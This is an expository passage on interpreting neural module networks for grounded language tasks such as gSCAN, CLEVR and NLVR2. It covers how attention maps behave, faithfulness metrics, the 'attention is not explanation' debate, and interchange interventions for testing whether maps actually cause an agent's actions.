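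The attention maps for "Walk to a small cylinder while spinning" show successive stages of training, from epoch 0 to epoch 16 (an epoch is usually one pass through the training examples). The "cylinder" module learns its word before the "small" module, which still confuses the order of sizes at epoch 8.

There are at least two plausible reasons for this. First, recognizing an object's shape does not depend on what else is on the grid, while "small" requires a comparison. Second, the "small" module depends on the map from "cylinder", so it can hardly learn which cylinder is smaller until that map is usable. The second reason fits Kuo and colleagues' suggestion in the robot-planner paper that words the network already handles well help to train the words it does not. The printed maps show the order of learning for one command and cannot separate the two explanations.

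### One match, two matches, none

At epoch 0 the maps are uniform or random. A trained module can produce a uniform map too, because of how softmax works. Softmax gives a cell with score $s_i$ the weight

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $j$ runs over all the cells. As an illustration, take a module that gives a score of 5 to every cell that matches its word and 0 to every other cell on a 6-by-6 grid. Since $e^5$ is about 148 and $e^0$ is 1, the weights are:

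| Matching cells | Calculation | Weight of each match | Weight of every other cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 148 / (148 + 35) | 0.81 | 0.005 |
| Two | 148 / (148 + 148 + 34) | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| None | 1 / 36 | – | 0.028 |

The module gives each match the same high score in the first two rows, yet the peak of the map falls by almost half. A single match with a score of about 3.35 would also have a weight of 0.45. The height of the peak therefore depends on both the module's confidence and the number of matches. A program that records only the highest weight can't tell these two cases apart, but someone who sees the whole map can, because only one has a second peak.

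A match's weight also depends on the size of the grid. On the 12-by-12 grid that gSCAN uses for long action sequences, a single match with a score of 5 gets a weight of 0.51.

When no cell matches, the map is flat. It would be just as flat if every cell had a score of 5, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. A flat map can therefore mean that nothing matches or that everything does, and an untrained module may also produce one. Because the weights must always sum to one, there is no separate value for "nothing here".

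This does little harm in gSCAN, where Ruis and colleagues ensure that every command has exactly one possible target. It would matter much more for a question such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?", where the answer may be no.

### Small circles and small yellow circles

In the published example, "small" passes its map to "yellow", so the network looks for small circles before yellow ones. Whether this order is a problem depends on what "small" means. Ruis and colleagues settle this when they generate grids. For "the small square", they add a larger square of any colour, and for "the small yellow square", they add a larger yellow square. "Small" is therefore relative to other objects of the same shape, and of the same colour if the command names one. A small yellow square may be larger than a red square on the same grid.

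In a grid with a red circle of size 1 and yellow circles of sizes 2 and 4, the small yellow circle is the one of size 2. Strictly filtering for "yellow" and then for "small" finds that circle. In the opposite order, the "small" filter keeps only the red circle, because it is the smallest, and the "yellow" filter then has nothing to select. A real gSCAN grid for this kind of command would have two red circles or none, but one red circle is enough to show the problem.

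Graded weights can avoid this. Suppose "small" gives each circle a score equal to minus its size, and "yellow" removes the red circle and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

| | Red, size 1 | Yellow, size 2 | Yellow, size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict "small" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict "yellow" after it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded "small" | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Graded "yellow" after it | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

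The correct circle ends up with most of the weight, although it came second in the map for "small". The module for "small" has no information about the colour in the command, so its map can be good for the step it performs and still put most of the weight on the wrong object. A person who looked only at that map might conclude that the module had failed.

A neater map can be worse for the network. If "small" scored each circle at minus five times its size, its map would have 0.993 on the red circle and look almost perfect. The features of the correct circle would then reach "yellow" at less than 1 per cent of their original strength. "Yellow" could still recover the target in exact arithmetic, but it may not in a trained network.

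A plausible map for "small" also doesn't show how the module picks a circle. The module might compare the circles' sizes, or it might have learned a fixed cut-off that accepts sizes 1 and 2. Both rules lead to the right circle in this example, but the cut-off fails if the yellow circles have sizes 3 and 4. Telling the rules apart requires keeping the same command, changing the sizes and checking whether the attention weight still goes to the smaller yellow circle.

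The behaviour of Kuo and colleagues' semantic-parse network gives some evidence that it interprets "small" by comparing sizes rather than by using a fixed list of small sizes. In gSCAN's test of relative size, the target is a circle of size 2 that is the smallest of its kind, and the training commands never refer to a circle of that size as "small". The network carried out 77 per cent of these commands, against 97 per cent of ordinary ones. This score overstates how well the network compares sizes because, as Ruis and colleagues point out, an agent that ignores the size word can choose correctly half the time when the command names the colour.

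### Scoring the maps

Printed examples don't show how often the maps are right. Mascharka and colleagues measured this for their Transparency by Design network (TbD-net), which is built from operation modules for CLEVR questions. They trained it with the correct layout for each question. Modules that find or filter objects can pass on only attention maps, which the receiving modules have to use.

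They also replaced softmax. Their example is an image with cars in it. With one car, softmax can give the car full attention, but with two it has to give each car one half. TbD-net instead applies a sigmoid to each position separately:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_i}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on other cells' scores. If a match scores 2.5 and any other cell scores −2.5, softmax would produce the same weights as in the earlier example, since the difference is still 5. The sigmoid gives 0.92 to every match, however many there are, and 0.08 to every other cell. If nothing matches, the whole map stays at 0.08, which shows that there is no match.

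The drawback of the sigmoid is that weight on one cell no longer reduces the weight on another. In the example with one match, the 35 other cells have a combined weight of 2.7, about three times that of the match. Lower background scores would solve this, but the network learns them only if something in training rewards them.

Mascharka and colleagues found this kind of background noise in their first network. For example, the map for "large" had high weight on the large objects, none on the other objects, and a little on the empty background. They suggest that the later modules could ignore the background because it contained no objects, so the noise never led to a wrong answer and training didn't remove it. Training did remove weight on wrong objects, which could change the answer.

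The researchers generated 1,000 new images and 10,000 questions for the measurement. For each module that detects a property, such as "metal" or "cube", they calculated the centre of mass of each region it attended to and checked whether that point fell on a correct object. The program that draws CLEVR images can identify which pixels belong to which object, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand, as is often done with photographs. Precision is the share of attended regions whose centre of mass falls on a correct object, and recall is the share of correct objects found this way.

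| Version of the network | Recall | Precision | Correct answers on CLEVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.41 | 98.7 |
| With a penalty on attention | 0.92 | 0.90 | 98.5 |
| With the penalty and finer maps | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.1 |

The original network's precision was low mainly because it often attended to the background. When Mascharka and colleagues counted only attention on foreground objects, precision was 0.95. If that figure excludes only background regions, then about 41 of every 100 attended regions were on correct objects, 2 were on wrong objects and 57 were on the background.

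The penalty is a form of regularisation, a term added to training that favours simpler solutions. It adds the total weight in the maps, multiplied by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, to the quantity that training minimises, so any weight that does not help with the answers now slightly increases that quantity. With the penalty, precision more than doubled, while the share of correct answers fell by 0.2 percentage points. A network can evidently answer nearly all questions correctly with maps that mislead a person, and making the maps more precise need not improve the answers.

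The last row combines the penalty with maps of 28 by 28 positions instead of 14 by 14. The coarser maps could not separate objects that stood close together. In this case the answers improved along with the maps, probably because the finer image features helped both.

The centre of mass can't distinguish a tight region around an object from a wide, blurred one with the same centre. It can also make a correct map look wrong, because the centre of a single region that covers two correct objects may fall in the gap between them. The measure is of little use for relation modules, since the map for "right of the purple cylinder" should cover a whole area of the image, including places with no object.

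A more serious limit is that the scores come from images like those in training. Mascharka and colleagues also trained a network on CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR that restricts the colours of cubes and cylinders. In condition A, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two sets of colours. After training on condition A alone, the network answered 98.8 per cent of questions correctly in that condition and 75.4 per cent in condition B.

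The maps help explain the drop. In one image, the module for "cube" found the grey and blue cubes, missed a cyan cube and put some weight on a brown cylinder. The module for "brown" found a brown cylinder, although cylinders were never brown in training. Across the generated test images, the network identified an object's shape with probability 0.90 when the combination of shape and colour was familiar and 0.22 when it was not. For colour, the figures were 0.91 and 0.84.

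The "cube" module had therefore learned something closer to "cube in one of four colours". On condition A images, this rule picks out the same objects as "cube", so no map from those images could have shown the difference. Further training on 3,000 images from condition B raised the figure for shape in unfamiliar combinations from 0.22 to 0.81, but the figure for the original combinations fell from 0.90 to 0.77.

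### What a map leaves out

A map has one number per location, so it suits words that pick out objects or places, which "hesitantly" does not. "Walk to the circle hesitantly" and "walk to the circle cautiously" have the same target, so their maps could be identical even though the agent pauses in one case and looks left and right in the other. The published map for "while spinning" has the same problem, because there is no cell where a person could expect to see the spinning.

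The information that distinguishes these actions may be in the state, whose numbers a person cannot read directly. When an agent walks hesitantly, the grid looks the same at the start and end of each pause, but the correct action changes from staying to walking. The network can tell these two moments apart only if its state has changed, as with the two pushes that a heavy object needs. The attention map depends on the state, so it may change too, but it does not have to, and a person could not tell from a change in its weights that the agent had finished its pause.

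A correct map can accompany the wrong actions even when the command contains no adverb. Ruis and colleagues observed this in their conventional network, which also attends to grid cells. When the target lay to the south-west, a direction that never occurred in training, the network attended to the correct cell but failed every test. In 63 per cent of cases the agent ended in the target's row or column without reaching the target. The map identified the destination and gave no sign of the problem with the route. (Whether a map has any influence on the actions is a further question, which takes an intervention to answer.)

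Some modules do not produce a map. In TbD-net, Query modules extract a property such as colour, and Compare modules check whether two properties are the same. Both output 128 numbers for each position. Mascharka and colleagues do not regard this as a problem, because an idea like "what shape" does not correspond to a region of the image that a map could highlight. This reasoning holds for colour and shape, but Query modules also do the counting. If a map correctly marks two cylinders and the network outputs "three", a person can infer that the error came after the map, but cannot see how it arose.

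Researchers have tried to visualize such hidden steps using gradients, which measure how much the final output would change if a feature changed slightly. Mascharka and colleagues tested this on an earlier module network that passed features between all its modules. They plotted the step that should have found a brown cylinder, and the highlighted regions were unreliable. When they replaced a later module that looked up the cylinder's colour with one that looked up its size, the picture of the earlier step changed, although that step had performed the same computation on the same image.

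## Whether the attention map is the cause of the action

An agent can do the wrong thing while its maps mark the right cells. It could also do the right thing for reasons that have little to do with the cells a person sees marked. Kuo and colleagues treat the maps as an explanation of the agent's behaviour, which takes three premises:

- Modules exchange nothing but attention maps.
- A map means what it appears to mean. If most of the weight is on one cell, the module has picked out the object in that cell.
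- Later modules use the map in that sense.

If all three premises are true, the maps show why the agent acted as it did. Kuo and colleagues do not spell out the argument in these steps, and their experiments mainly address the premise about communication.

### What the modules send each other

The design guarantees that premise, since a word module passes only its map upwards. In Hu and colleagues' End-to-End Module Networks, by contrast, a later module can get information about a word directly from the question, and in Andreas and colleagues' 2015 system, the recurrent network bypasses the modules altogether.

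Kuo and colleagues tested how the restriction affects performance by comparing three versions of the network. In the semantic-parse network, each module passes on only its map. In the second version, each module passes on only its state, a vector of 20 numbers, and in the third it passes on both. The table gives the percentage of commands that each version carried out exactly, averaged over three runs.

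| Message between modules | A, random | B, yellow squares | C, red squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| State vector | 49.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| State vector and map | 96.1 | 79.4 | 43.9 |
| Map only | 96.7 | 94.9 | 67.7 |

On ordinary commands, the network loses nothing when the modules stop sending their state vectors, so the maps evidently carry all the information those commands require. On new combinations of words, the network did better without the vectors. But there were only three runs, and the results for vector plus map in condition B had a spread of 32.7 points. One poor run could account for much of the gap between 79.4 with the vectors and 94.9 without them.

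A map on the 6-by-6 grid contains 36 numbers and the vector only 20, so their sizes don't support the idea that the maps help because they are a narrow channel that forces the modules to keep to essentials. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot match the capacity of the two kinds of message.

A more likely reason is that each number in a map, unlike those in a state vector, has the same meaning in every module. Kuo and colleagues originally chose maps for this reason. It would also explain why adding the vector to the map made the network worse in condition C, even though the combined message contains everything in the map. The vector alone also failed on half of the ordinary commands, perhaps because nothing in it corresponds to a place on the grid until training creates the link.

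The restriction also implies, without any experiment, that the map as a whole is a cause of the action. Suppose an agent gets the commands "Walk to the circle" and "Walk to the square" on the same grid. The two networks differ only in the module at the leaf, and that module can affect the others only through its map. If the agent takes different routes, the difference in routes must come from a difference between the maps. But the wiring does not show which feature of the map has this effect, and it may not be the bright cell that a person notices.

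### What a map can carry besides a location

With a semantic parse, the module for "hesitantly" is the root of the network for both "Push the circle hesitantly" and "Pull the circle hesitantly". It has to produce a push in one case and a pull in the other, but it receives the same grid features in both, and the verb's module passes it only an attention map. The maps for "push" and "pull" must therefore differ in a way that identifies the verb. Otherwise the network would confuse pushing with pulling whenever a command contained an adverb, and it could hardly have scored 96.7 per cent in condition A. In a network built from a constituency parse, the verb-phrase module at the root depends on such a signal even without an adverb.

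Kuo and colleagues do not describe what form the signal takes. It might be visible, for example if "pull" put weight on the cell to which the object should move, or it might be a small difference in the weights. Suppose that "pull" puts 0.9 on the circle's cell and "push" puts 0.8 there, and that both spread the remainder evenly over the other 35 cells. Each of those cells then gets about 0.003 for "pull" and 0.006 for "push". A person would see the same bright cell in both maps. But the root module multiplies the grid features by these weights, so it could learn to pull when the features are slightly stronger. Training rewards only correct actions, so it would not discourage this encoding.

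It is doubtful at best, then, that the map of a verb means what it appears to mean. The premise is more plausible for words like "circle", which pick out a place, but even there it needs qualifying. In their paper on the robot planner, Kuo and colleagues write that the polarity of the maps is "irrelevant", because modules can communicate by highlighting features or by suppressing them. A dark patch over the cup may therefore convey the same information as a bright one. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) addresses polarity in attention more generally, evaluating explanation weights by whether they correctly indicate if a feature counts for or against the output. In the gSCAN network, softmax makes suppression awkward, though not impossible. A map that blanks out one cell can give the others an average of only 1/35 each, or about 0.03, so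 the next module would have to work with very faint features.

There is also some evidence against the premise that later modules use a map as a person would read it. The later modules in Mascharka and colleagues' first network were evidently unaffected by the weight on the empty background, which a person would take at face value. Mascharka and colleagues write that forcing their network to use attention ensures that it uses the attended regions in an intuitive way, but forcing a network to use a map does not determine how the network uses it.

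Even a correctly interpreted attention map may not determine the action, because each module also has a state. The action comes from the root's state, which depends on the root's map and on what the root has stored from earlier steps. The root could therefore store the target's position in the first step and then follow that stored position, while the maps continued to mark the target without affecting the action. In the robot planner, the last word's map feeds directly into the decision along with the output of its recurrent network, so the decision still doesn't depend on the map alone.

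Kuo and colleagues show the robot planner's attention maps for two commands that it failed to carry out. In the first case, the robot headed for a circle when it should have picked up a different object. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to the map for "cup", which was poor and seemed to confuse the cup with the circle. In the second, the maps highlighted the right objects, but the robot went to the triangle, tried to pick it up from a bad position and left for the house without it. Kuo and colleagues say the maps do not explain this failure. Their explanation of the first failure is plausible, but it rests on the poor map and the error occurring together. To confirm it, they would have to shift the attention weight to the cup and see whether the robot went there instead.

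### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who work on text have argued about a similar inference since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined networks that classify a text or answer a question about it. In these networks, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. Attention gives each state a weight, and a final layer makes its prediction from the weighted sum. People often highlight the words with the most weight and present them as the reason for the prediction.

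An explanation is faithful if it shows what produced the output. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in the prediction when a word was left out. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. On a set of film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers the agreement by mixing information from different words. The network's state at a word such as "waste" may contain information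 from the whole review, so weight on that state is not necessarily weight on that word.

To see whether different weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. It was often tiny even when a few words had most of the weight. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for questions), and found them for many texts. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", with the same prediction. An exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. When the network had found evidence of the disease, shuffling the weights changed its prediction a lot, probably because a few words were decisive.

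Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the experiments on alternative weights. The parts of a network that compute attention are trained together with the rest, so the network would not have produced the weights that an experimenter inserts by hand. Jain and Wallace also had a great deal of freedom because they searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that the existence of another explanation does not make the original one false.

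They also proposed their own tests. One trained the network with uniform attention weights to find out whether it needed attention at all. On two sets of news articles it hardly did, and they comment that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Another took the attention weights from a trained network and fixed them in a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark words that matter, they should help the simple network too.

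For a fairer adversary, they trained a whole second network to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$ are the predictions of the adversary and the original network, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their attention weights. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predictions. KL grows as the two sets of weights diverge, and $\lambda$ determines how much that counts. The adversary uses one set of parameters for every text, so it can no longer set attention weights independently for each one.

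The table shows some of the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.879 |
| Simple, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Simple, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

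The learned weights helped the simple network much more than the adversary's did, so they are not arbitrary. On a third task, about anaemia, the adversary's weights worked just as well. On film reviews, one adversary also matched the original predictions to within 0.014 on average with clearly different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should concern anyone who wants one true explanation from attention. They conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one.

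Later work has not settled the matter. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) called an early resolution unlikely, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. By 2025 a middle position was common. Lin, Basu and colleagues write in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) that attention should not be directly equated with explanation but helps researchers diagnose errors and form hypotheses.

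Some researchers now test causes by changing a network's internal state rather than by interpreting its attention. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such an experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images and has no word modules. The researchers ran the model on 197 pairs of images, one normal and one altered, with the same question for both. At one of the model's 36 layers at a time, they then replaced the state at the end of the question in the normal image's run with the state from the altered image's run, and measured how the scores for the answers 1 to 9 changed.

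### Which arguments apply to word modules

The most damaging finding for attention in text is that shuffling the weights often makes no difference, but this finding applies least to word-module networks. In a text classifier, information about every word reaches the output whatever the weights are, because the states are mixed and a review usually has many words that support the same label. In a word-module network, the module above "circle" gets information about the word only through the map. If every map were uniform, with 1/36 on each cell, the agent would behave identically for "Walk to the circle" and "Walk to the square" on the same grid, so the network does need its attention. The target is also a single object, which makes the diabetes records, with their few decisive words, a closer parallel than the film reviews.

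A cell's features also mix in information about its surroundings, just as the state at "waste" may contain information from the rest of the review. Several different attention maps could therefore give the root module enough information to find the same target.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about freedom also applies, at least to single steps, because the agent has only six actions. If the circle is two cells ahead and the square is three cells ahead, an attention map for either object leads to the same first move. Comparing one action at a time would therefore produce many trivial "alternative explanations", so an experiment should compare whole routes on grids where the objects lie in different directions.

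The objection to inserting attention weights by hand matters most when designing a test. Each module is trained on maps that other modules produce, and a map drawn by an experimenter may be unlike any of them. If the agent then fails, it may be because the map is unfamiliar. This is a good reason to insert maps that the network itself has produced.

### Swapping one map for another

In a grid with a circle north of the agent and a square to the east, an experimenter can give the agent the command "Walk to the circle" and replace the attention map from "circle" with one that marks the square. If the agent then walks to the square, the map has determined where it goes.

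Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, provide a method for such tests, which they call an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs a network on two inputs, a base and a source, saves one internal part from the source run and puts it into the base run. Their example is a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at some location, and then adds $z$. If this is right, replacing the contents of that location should give

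$$x' + y' + z$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ come from the source. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the network's answers agree with the hypothesis for every pair of inputs, the location contains the sum and the network uses it as the sum. When the other steps pass the same test, the simple procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the procedure and on the corresponding parts of the network have the same effects.

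Geiger and colleagues contrast this with probing, in which researchers train a small model to read information from a network's internal state. A probe can find information that the network never uses. Looking at an attention map has the same weakness, because a person may correctly read the circle's location from the map even if the next module responds to some other feature of it.

In the word-module network, a swap that uses "Walk to the square" on the same grid as the source cannot show how the map works if the experimenter replaces the map at every step. The "walk" module then receives exactly what it would receive under that command, and nothing else in the network depends on the word that differs between the two commands. If the agent normally carries out "Walk to the square", it will go to the square whether the map works through its bright cell or through a code that only the modules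 use.

A more informative source of maps is a run with the same command but the objects swapped. The experimenter runs "Walk to the circle" on a second grid, with the circle to the east and the square to the north, and saves the maps from the "circle" module. When used in the original grid, these maps mark the square's cell, but they still carry any faint pattern that the module uses to encode its word. If the agent now goes to the square, the marked location determines its route. If it goes to the circle or wanders, later modules must be using the map differently from how a person reads it.

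A further test would put all of the attention map's weight on its peak cell. If the agent still reached the target, the faint weights would be unnecessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the modules never received such a map in training. If the maps for "push" and "pull" have the same peak, this change would make them identical, and the agent would probably fail to distinguish the two verbs.

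The timing of the swap also matters, because replacing only the later maps leaves the modules with states based on the earlier ones. If the agent still goes to the circle after a late swap, it is probably relying on its memory. Any of these tests would also need a comparison to show how much disturbance a swap causes by itself. In the 2026 experiment on Qwen, for example, the researchers repeated some swaps with an unrelated image that matched the topic, the question and the counts.

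One agent on one grid would prove little, so the results should be a score over many swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction of the hypothesis. They illustrate it with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. The hypothesis is that one unit represents the first input and another unit represents the second. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the units compute

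$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

and the network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. When both inputs are true, the sum is 1.05, and in every other case it is at most 0.55, so the network is always right.

Suppose the base is (true, false) and we replace $h_2$ with its value for (false, true). According to the hypothesis, both units now represent "true", so the output should be "true". But $h_1$ is 0.45 and $h_2$ is 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the network outputs "false". The sum normally exceeds the threshold only because each unit also contains a little of the other input. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an accuracy of 81.25 per cent. These leaks of 0.05 are easy to overlook in a picture, but the right answer depends on them, as it might on faint weights in an attention map.

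No one seems to have published a test of this kind on a modular grounded network. Kuo and colleagues report no experiment that replaces one map with another, and the instructions for *compositional gscan* cover displaying the maps but not changing them. Lin and colleagues describe the use of causal interventions on models that combine images and text as still relatively limited.

The nearest case is another experiment in the paper by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, in which a conventional network without word modules follows ReaSCAN commands on a grid. The researchers used interchange interventions to train the network. They wrote a simple causal model of the task, matched its variables to groups of the network's internal numbers, and trained the network to respond to swaps of those numbers as the causal model responds to swaps of its variables. They report that this training beat the alternatives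 they tried, both on new combinations and in how closely the network followed the causal model. However, someone has to write the causal model first, so the method requires more than end-task supervision.

In a conventional network, researchers also have to decide where to look for each variable. Geiger, Lu and colleagues had to search many possible locations when they analysed BERT, a general-purpose language model. A word-module network would be easier to analyse because, by design, whatever "circle" contributes to the action is in the map from the "circle" module.

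## Whether each module does the job its name suggests

People who read a layout take the module names as a description of what the network does, and that description is accurate only to the extent that each module does what its name suggests. If an experimenter swaps two maps and the agent then walks to whatever the "circle" map marks, later modules evidently use that map as a location, but the "circle" module may still mark something other than circles. In the CLEVR experiment with restricted colours, for example, the "cube" module had learned to find cubes in only four colours.

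### Faithful and plausible explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how a model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) later set out rules for testing faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with two extreme cases. A copy of all a network's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could understand. If researchers asked people which features they would use for a task and presented the answers as the network's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the network.

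Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the program reached its prediction.

An explanation can help people even if it isn't faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words played no part in the answer.

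Two of their rules apply directly to module networks. First, a claim that a model is interpretable by design needs to be tested before it is accepted. Second, a test of faithfulness should not use correct answers supplied by people, because these reflect what people think the model should do, and an explanation method also has to work when the model's predictions are wrong. They also recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness, since probably no method would meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

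### Module-wise faithfulness

In a module network, the layout itself serves as the explanation. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", it might be:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

To check whether all the dogs are black, the layout has the network count the dogs, count the black dogs and compare the two numbers. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) describe a case in which one of two dogs was not black. Their basic network correctly answered "false", but its *find* module had missed a dog. They say that *find* was also doing the work of *filter*, picking out black dogs directly. Following the layout from there would mean comparing one with one and answering "true", so the network must have reached "false" in a way the layout does not describe.

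Subramanian and colleagues call a network module-wise faithful if each module has learned its intended operation. They judge this by whether each module's outputs are similar to what a person would expect. They supply the correct layout during the test, so a parser's mistakes do not count against the modules.

This looks more like a measure of correctness than of faithfulness, and it appears to break the rule against using answers supplied by people. Lyu and colleagues argue more generally that comparing an explanation with human intuition tests only plausibility, unless one assumes that models reason as people do. But in the same survey they describe a module's failure to perform its intended function as a problem of faithfulness.

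These positions are compatible because the two kinds of test use human answers differently. In a typical plausibility test, people decide which words ought to matter and researchers compare a heat map with their choice. In a module network, the layout already implies that *find* returns the dogs, and researchers use the human answers to check whether it does. If *find* regularly returns only black dogs, the layout describes the network incorrectly, even if it looks sensible.

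A module's outputs can be correct even when the layout misdescribes how the network reached its answer. For example, the *find* module may mark every dog correctly and get a perfect score while the counting module uses the image instead of the marks. A low score can also mislead, because "find safety pins" may be a fair description of a module that detects safety pins but usually misses them. Module-wise faithfulness therefore complements the map swaps of the last section but cannot replace them, since only an intervention shows whether later modules use an output.

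### Scoring boxes in photographs

The visual test uses NLVR2, in which the network has to decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. A separate object detector, Faster R-CNN, draws 36 boxes around likely objects in each image. LXMERT, a pretrained model of images and text, then turns the boxes and words into vectors. Each module gives every box a probability, independently of the other boxes.

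Subramanian and colleagues had experts annotate 536 examples and scored four types of module. *Find* and *filter* work as in the example about dogs. *With-relation* keeps objects that stand in a given relation to others, and *relocate* moves from one object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue. The scoring goes as follows:

1. The annotator draws a box around every object that the module ought to return.
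2. The program compares each detector box with each drawn box. It divides the area they share by the total area they cover, and counts the two as aligned if the result is above 0.5. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, come to exactly 0.5 and just fail.
3. A detector box counts as selected if the module gives it a probability above 0.5.
4. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are aligned with a drawn box.
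5. Recall is the share of drawn boxes that are aligned with at least one selected box.
6. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If *find* selects four boxes in a photograph of three dogs and two of them are correct, precision is 2/4, or 0.5. If the two correct boxes are on different dogs, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. If both are on the same dog, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40. Precision counts the detector's boxes and recall counts the annotated boxes because a detector often draws several boxes around one object.

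The published scores are averages over examples, so the average F1 can be far lower than both the average precision and the average recall. The least faithful network averages 0.39 for precision, 0.39 for recall and 0.11 for F1. This can happen when precision and recall are high in different examples. If one example has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse, precision and recall both average 0.55, but F1 is 0.18 in each example.

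### Scoring spans of text

The second test uses DROP, a set of questions about passages of text, many of them reports of American football games. Answering often takes counting, sorting or arithmetic. Here a module distributes a total weight of one over the words of the passage. For 215 questions, Subramanian and colleagues marked the stretches of text, or spans, that each module should pick out. They score a module by

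$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

where $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the correct spans and $p_j$ is the weight on word $j$. The inner sum is the total weight on one span. A lower score is better.

If a passage mentions two touchdowns and *find* puts 0.5 on each, the score is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If it puts 0.98 on one and 0.01 on the other, the score is 4.63, so missing a span raises the score sharply. An even split gives the best possible score, which is still above 0 because the two spans have to share the weight. The best possible score rises with the number of spans, so totals from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

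### A counting module that did other modules' work

The table gives the results on NLVR2. All the module networks used correct layouts, both in training and in the test.

| Network | Correct answers (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7 | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.33 |
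| Graph-count, pretrained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, isolated words and pretrained modules | 68.7 | 0.47 |
| Best possible with the detector's boxes | – | 0.89 |

The first three module networks differ only in how they count. Layer-count multiplies each box's image features by that box's probability, adds up the results and passes the sum through a small trained network, which outputs a number. Because it has the features, it can learn to recognise the objects itself. In one example, *find* gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet Layer-count still output the correct number, three. Training rewards only the final answer, so once the counting module can produce it, training does little to improve *find* and *filter*.

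Sum-count has no trained weights and just adds up the probabilities:

$$\text{count} = \sum_i p_i$$

If the sum is too low, training can correct it only by raising the probabilities that the modules below produce, so the correction reaches *find* and *filter* directly. But Sum-count is crude. It counts a dog with three overlapping boxes three times, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each as one object that isn't there.

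Graph-count is a compromise. It treats the boxes as points in a graph and learns to merge those that overlap and ignore those with low probability. It has fewer than 300 trained parameters and no access to the image features. Its faithfulness score was the same as Sum-count's, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

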